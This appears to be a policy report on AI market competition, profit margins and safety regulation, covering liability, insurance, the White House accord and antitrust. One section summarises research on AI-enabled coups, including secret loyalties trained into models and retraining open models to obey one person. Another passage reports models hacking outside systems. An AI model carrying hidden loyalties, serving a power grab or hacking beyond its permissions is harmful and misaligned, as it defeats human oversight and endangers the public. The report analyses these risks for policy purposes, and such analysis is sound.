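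These positions are not permanent. Goldstein and Salib note that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia, and the 2023 market shares are already old. The OECD says that high concentration alone does not prove harm, because much depends on how the companies behave.

Companies that distribute AI can gain too. When Microsoft includes an AI assistant in office software that a business already buys, the assistant seems free, and a separate developer can hardly undercut it. The cloud marketplaces that bring in much of Anthropic's revenue also gain bargaining power if customers no longer care which model they get.

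Ownership of computing power depends little on the profit margins of AI models, because the biggest cloud companies have other income and can rent out more machines if cheaper models bring in more users. Developers that rent from these companies may become more dependent on them as their own profits shrink.

In 2024 the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra warned that this dependence could reduce competition. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their research, points to the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. A cloud company with a stake in one developer could give it computing power on good terms and make rivals pay more or wait. The OECD shares this concern and adds that companies that own their infrastructure can more easily bear high energy prices and expensive loans.

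### Whether the market for models will concentrate

Korinek and Vipra also explain why a fierce price war might give way to monopoly. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the average cost of serving a unit is

F / q + c

where F is the training cost, q is the number of units sold and c is the serving cost per unit. If F is 150 and c is 0.4, a single developer selling 1,000 units has an average cost of 0.55. Two developers selling 500 each have an average cost of 0.70. The larger developer can charge a price that its smaller rivals cannot survive. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can always serve it more cheaply than several could.

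The economists Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among AI companies. By October 2024, 14 companies had built models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92%. But training costs were rising because the computing power used for leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years. Korinek and Vipra feared that the market could "tip", as social media had, with almost everyone ending up on the same few systems.

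They identified three ways a leader could strengthen its position. More users give it more data to improve its model. People get used to one system and don't want to learn another. And a developer with better AI can use it to build its next model faster than rivals can build theirs.

Goldstein and Salib disagree that AI is a natural monopoly, because they think training costs are small compared with the market for AI and the cost of matching an existing model halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that waits two years pays an eighth as much. A follower that pays a tenth of the leader's training cost needs only a tenth of the leader's sales to reach the same average cost. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will be decisive, because developers increasingly improve models by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check.

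So far, the growing number of developers supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number with a model that was the best available at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and few models remained the best at their price for more than a few months.

But these figures are weak evidence about the danger that one developer uses AI to pull away from the rest. That could happen quickly, after years in which the market looked competitive. Goldstein and Salib explain why an old model soon becomes cheap to copy, but the developer with the best model still has capabilities that nobody else has. They also deliberately leave out companies that own several parts of the supply chain, which worry Korinek and Vipra most.

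### What happens if independent developers fail

A price war could reduce the number of companies at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI, while Google and Meta can fund it with advertising revenue. Suppose an independent developer and a large technology group each lose $5 million a month on AI. The independent developer has $100 million in the bank, so it runs out of money after 20 months. The group earns $50 million a month from other products and can continue indefinitely. If its rival's exit raises its profit by $10 million a month, it recovers the $100 million it lost in 10 months.

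The group can recover its losses only if customers have no other cheap option. Open-weight models limit how far it can raise prices afterwards, at least for work those models can do. But many of these models also come from companies with other income, such as Alibaba and Nvidia, and those companies could stop releasing them.

History gives some reason to expect failures. Narayanan and Kapur write that American railroads returned an estimated 15% a year until 1860, but that many later went bankrupt when there were too many lines. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies built far more capacity than they could sell, and their shares lost about $2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that a colleague, Mihir Kshirsagar, blames regulation more than competition for the low profits of railroad, electricity and telephone companies.

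Recent AI history suggests that lower profits may not limit the leading companies' power. Goldstein and Salib note that Google seemed certain to dominate in 2017, when it had the money, the computing power and a newly invented type of model that today's systems are based on, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Anthropic's reserves would also last several years even if its sales didn't grow, though OpenAI is in more danger because it depends on outside money.

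An independent developer in financial trouble might not disappear. Amazon and Google, for example, are part-owners and suppliers of Anthropic, so they would have good reasons to rescue it. A rescue would probably give them more control. The trust and the founders who now control Anthropic might have to give up some of their power, and with it their ability to put safety ahead of profit.

Such a shake-out would be the worst outcome for people who hope that thin margins will spread power. Profits on models would have fallen, but the surviving companies could become more powerful, and they would also own data centers, office software and advertising networks. The race might still become safer, because in Gan's model catastrophe is less likely with two developers than with three.

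### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The most extreme concern about corporate power is that someone could use AI to take over a country, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation, which removes one of the oldest protections against tyranny.

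The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which a government might then use throughout its armed forces. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The plotters could come from a government, an AI company, or both.

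Exclusive access makes all of these plans more likely to succeed, because people without equally capable AI may not discover the plot in time. People who have it can use it to search for hidden loyalties, defend their computer systems and organize resistance.

This kind of power depends little on profit, because a developer can use a model before selling it. Competition may push the price of last year's model close to its serving cost while a few employees use a much stronger unreleased one. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

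Thin margins do not prevent a company from controlling vast computing power. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, each leading AI company has $10 trillion in annual revenue and spends 99% of it, mainly on computing power and energy. If a company's leaders diverted a tenth of those resources for their own purposes, they would have nearly $1 trillion worth a year, about ten times the company's profit. Customers would notice a large cut in service, but possibly too late.

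Whether lower profits limit a leading company's power depends on why margins are thin. If several rivals have almost equally good models, nobody has exclusive access, and the competition that lowers profits also makes a takeover harder. But if cheap models compete only for simple work, they can cut a leading developer's income while its best system remains far ahead. Most of the 2026 price cuts were of this second type, since they mainly affected small models.

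Even close competition between companies might not protect ordinary people. Carvalho argues that powerful people have historically had to share wealth and political rights because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI and robots replace those people, the powerful have less reason to share. Carvalho does not think this danger depends on how easily rivals can catch up with the leading AI company. Several competing companies could all sell AI to a government that no longer needs its citizens.

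Widely available models are the main check on exclusive access. A court, newspaper or opposition party can run a strong open-weight model on its own machines without permission from the company or government it is investigating. Nobody can cut off its access or secretly change its copy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, so that no group has them alone.

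Open models offer less protection against the leading companies' power if they lag behind those companies' models. A lag of a few months, as in July 2026, may be short enough while progress is steady, but not if automated research produces years' worth of progress in those months.

Free access also helps people who want to do harm, since they can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. A general planning a coup could retrain the model to follow only his orders, without the developer finding out. In a small country with weak institutions, an open model might make a takeover easier, even if it made one harder in the country where the leading developer is based.

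Developers can share a model without releasing its weights by giving courts, legislatures, outside researchers and rival companies access to the version their own staff use. This would reduce the danger of exclusive access while keeping most attackers from getting the model. But developers could withdraw access, perhaps when others needed it most.

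## Rules that could protect safety without protecting profits

The arguments for and against thin profit margins both assume that safety work is largely voluntary. If governments enforced a minimum, the argument against thin margins would apply only to work beyond that minimum. The argument for thin margins would weaken much less, because a compulsory test does not reduce a rich company's power or its incentive to race. People who want low profits in order to limit that power and racing would still want them, and would worry less about safety budgets.

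Governments could set a minimum safety standard through binding duties or liability and compulsory insurance. They could also pay for safety research or allow developers to slow down together. These policies differ in who pays for them and how well they would survive a price war.

### Binding safety duties

When a safety rule applies to every developer, none gains an advantage by skipping the work it requires. In the earlier example, safety checks raise the cost of serving a unit from 0.40 to 0.42. If every developer must run them, even a fierce price war stops lowering prices near 0.42, and customers pay for the checks. The costs of pre-release testing and safety staff are harder to pass on to customers. When prices are close to serving costs, developers have to cover these expenses with investors' money or income from other businesses, and some may leave the market.

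Three laws apply specifically to the most capable models:

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Largest fine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company offering such a model in the EU, with the strictest duties generally starting at 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026 |
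| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

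The European rules come closest to setting a real minimum standard for safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) credits them with raising safety standards for all developers at once. The American laws mainly hold a company to its own published framework, which it can rewrite if it explains the change. In February 2026, when California's law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. A developer short of money could weaken its framework in the same way.

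The fines also differ greatly in size. At an annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes, while 3% of its revenue is $1.5 billion. A fine based on revenue also takes a larger share of gross profit when margins shrink. In the worked example, 3% of revenue equals 5% of gross profit before the price cut and 7% afterwards.

California's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, so some of the strongest models in the world may be exempt from the duties that apply to each new model. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

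The future of the state laws is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) describes the order as an attempt to do by executive action what Congress had failed to do by legislation, and notes that it does not mention California's law. The White House later proposed that Congress override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted the proposal by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The administration has also influenced AI companies through what Axios calls a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions with few published standards. Such interventions can make one company more careful, but they don't assure it that its rivals will face the same costs.

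### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of controls and audits, which Gan describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
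2. An internal team makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord includes no penalties, does not limit the speed of development, and does not require companies to publish their audit results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

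Each company pays for its own controls, so the accord is vulnerable to a price war. A company can quietly reduce its internal team. Dismissing an outside auditor would be harder to hide, but the company could still choose a cheaper or less demanding one. The accord mentions that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later, which would prevent some of this. But Gan found that audits alone would not slow the race.

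An audit also helps only if managers act on its findings. On the day the accord was signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have heard those warnings, but the accord gives the committee no specific power to stop a release.

### Why ordinary liability weakens when money is short

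Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. In principle this gives the developer a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, and a regulator doesn't need to know which precautions work best. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the damages it might owe.

Liability gives the least incentive to prevent accidents to the developers that thin margins have hurt most. Suppose a developer with assets of 20 has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs 1,000. The expected harm is 10 a year, but the developer expects to lose only 0.2, because it would go bankrupt after paying 20. Halving the risk for 2 a year would save society 5 but the developer only 0.1, so the developer has no financial reason to do it. If a price war then halves its assets, it would save only 0.05.

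### How much liability would stop a race

A race weakens liability further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals that could each deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, each rival loses D, whichever deployed it.

Deploying first is therefore worth

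πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the other rival deploy is worth

−(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. The developer therefore prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is 0.8. Each rival is willing to deploy once the prize reaches 12.5. At a prize of 20, a rival loses 14 on average by deploying, but 20 by waiting while the other deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes in which rivals rationally deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which here runs from 12.5 to 37.5. When both rivals' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 62.5.

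A private liability P, which only the deploying company pays, changes the comparison because it does not cancel out. The company now deploys once V reaches

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

With a liability of 100, a developer waits until the prize is worth 37.5, and with a liability of 200, it waits until the prize is worth 62.5. Tan's general result is that liability has to equal 2D, twice what each rival would lose in a catastrophe, for a developer to wait as long as is best for the two rivals together.

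No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, and nobody could collect the money if humanity did not survive. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. The deposit could be smaller than the formula suggests, because a developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose it. In the formula, the developer pays only if its system proves unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example. A certain loss of 40 would deter it as much as a 20% chance of losing 200.

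Smaller liabilities also help, since any increase in P makes developers wait longer. But a company may still give up its deposit if it expects to dominate the world by winning. Tan would therefore combine liability with prize-sharing, which guarantees the loser part of the winner's gains. In the example, a 40% share for the loser would have the same effect as a liability of 200.

The model assumes that if one rival waits, the other deploys. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful result by studying rivals who can still choose whether to start racing. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI developers can still wait for one another.

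A deposit is more reliable than ordinary liability when margins are thin, because the money is already set aside. But it favors rich companies. Anthropic could deposit $50 billion from its reserves, while OpenAI would have to raise more than it currently loses in a year, and a small developer could not take part.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can spread this cost over time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how an insurer can also act as a private regulator by inspecting a company, setting conditions for coverage and charging more for dangerous practices. If the developer in the earlier example had to buy coverage of 500 for its 1% risk, a fair premium would be 5 a year. Spending 2 on precautions that halved the risk would cut the premium by 2.5, so the precautions would now pay for themselves. The developer would also have to pay the premium in a bad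 year, when it might otherwise neglect the risk.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout cites critics who have found that some insurers set prices too low to gain market share or helped customers avoid liability with box-checking exercises. A price war among insurers could therefore weaken safety for much the same reason as a price war among AI developers.

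For this reason, Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. The requirement should encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally one that the insured companies own together, so that each has a reason to monitor the others. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout expects insurance to help less with ordinary product failures because customers already punish those. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article.

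Developers would pay the premiums and pass on what they could to customers. But coverage would have a limit. Anthropic itself has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so the largest losses would probably remain uninsured.

### Public money for safety research

Governments can pay for safety research regardless of how much developers earn. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much such spending might be worth. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

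In most of the scenarios that Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue, or $6 trillion over 20 years. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans is worth $34 trillion, so the spending would be worthwhile if it removed just under a fifth of that risk.

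This calculation shows what a reduction in risk is worth, but not whether more spending would achieve it. Researchers may not have enough promising projects to use $300 billion a year. A smaller program could still add a lot of computing power. At $3 per chip per hour, $1 billion would rent about 38,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year.

Public researchers also need access to the newest models. PYMNTS reported in 2026 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Taxpayers pay for such tests, so a price war does not directly threaten their funding. But the developer still bears the cost of waiting for the results, and it could respond to public funding by cutting its own research.

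A developer could also respond to more productive safety research by moving faster, which in Gan's model cancels 26 to 34% of the gain. Public funding therefore replaces the staff and computing power that thin margins might take away, but does little to make developers wait.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model with a voluntary scheme that would fund safety research from the gains of the race. Taxpayers would not have to pay, but general taxation is a steadier source of funding. If the scheme's money came from current profits, a price war would reduce it just when developers were cutting their own budgets.

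### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

Developers could agree to slow down together, which would require no public money. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" hoped to make this possible. Developers would give up some sales of new models, and customers would wait longer for them. But US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to release better products can look like one.

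Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal, whatever their purpose. They judge many other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead lists several kinds of safety cooperation, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing test methods leaves companies free to compete, but a pause is legally riskier because it restricts what they produce.

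The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defense because antitrust law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would therefore have little chance of defending an agreement to keep prices high to pay for safety research.

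If two developers agree not to train a more capable model until outside evaluators have tested the current one, they can still undercut each other on everything they already sell. If they instead agree to raise their price from 0.7 to 1, a customer buying 100 units pays 30 more for the same models, and the developers don't have to spend the extra money on safety. Gan therefore distinguishes rules on safety and pacing from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

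Even so, a pacing agreement can increase profits. If a model earns a gross profit of 30 a month and the agreement keeps it competitive for 12 months instead of six, the total doubles from 180 to 360. This happens only if companies outside the agreement do not catch up. If they do, the participants lose both their lead and their margins, and those with little money will be the first to want to leave.

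It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies are using safety as an excuse to protect profits. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". In March, White House official Ryan Baasch had described the rivalry among at least five frontier developers as "a blessing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

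AI companies that coordinate can face legal risk even without a formal agreement. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which may have hurt paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Felstead points out that the possibility of such a case can discourage cooperation that would be legal.

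Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption. Several preferred official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. One contributor noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the law allows agencies to weigh safety against lost competition. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the panel did not simply support what the leading AI companies wanted.

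Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the pace of development itself, since companies don't need an agreement with one another to obey a law. According to Jordan Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a narrower bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about threats. That might help developers respond to attacks, but it would not let them agree on a pause.

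### Whether compliance costs favor large companies

Jordan Mills also reports the objection that OpenAI and Anthropic support safety rules partly to keep out smaller rivals. Many compliance costs are fixed. If they came to a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.03% from one the size of Anthropic. The smaller company would lose money if its profit margin had been 3%.

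Lawmakers can exempt companies whose revenue falls below a threshold, as California does for some of its duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer that gives away a powerful model may earn very little, and would then face fewer duties than a company selling a weaker one. A price war can also push a developer's revenue below the threshold without making its models safer.

A better rule would depend on what a model can do. It would require simple tests for most models and expensive tests only for those that show dangerous abilities. Public evaluators could run the expensive tests so that small developers don't have to pay for them. Deposits and insurance are harder to make affordable, because a small company can cause as much harm as a large one but has less money to cover it. Using them to protect the public may mean accepting fewer competitors.

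### Foreign and downloadable models

Domestic rules can also leave careful developers competing with foreign companies that ignore those rules. Europe's law partly avoids this by covering any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. American rules could cover businesses that use foreign models and companies that host those models for others. For example, regulators could require tests before Airbnb used a new version of Qwen.

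Such rules would protect careful developers from being undercut in their home market because they would also apply to foreign models, as car safety standards apply to imported cars. But they would not cover someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Mandatory pre-release tests would at least cover domestic open-weight developers, but foreign governments would have to enforce them on their own companies.

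In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries gain little by abandoning safety rules to stay ahead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a faster pace may bring only a brief advantage. Abiri also cites a review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on companies' ability to compete. That evidence applies better to ordinary testing costs than to a long pause in a race where a few months might decide the outcome.

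The rapid spread of AI also limits what domestic rules can achieve, because a dangerous ability that one country restricts may soon be available from another. A restriction can still give people time to prepare, as Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview did in the five months before Zhipu released its model.
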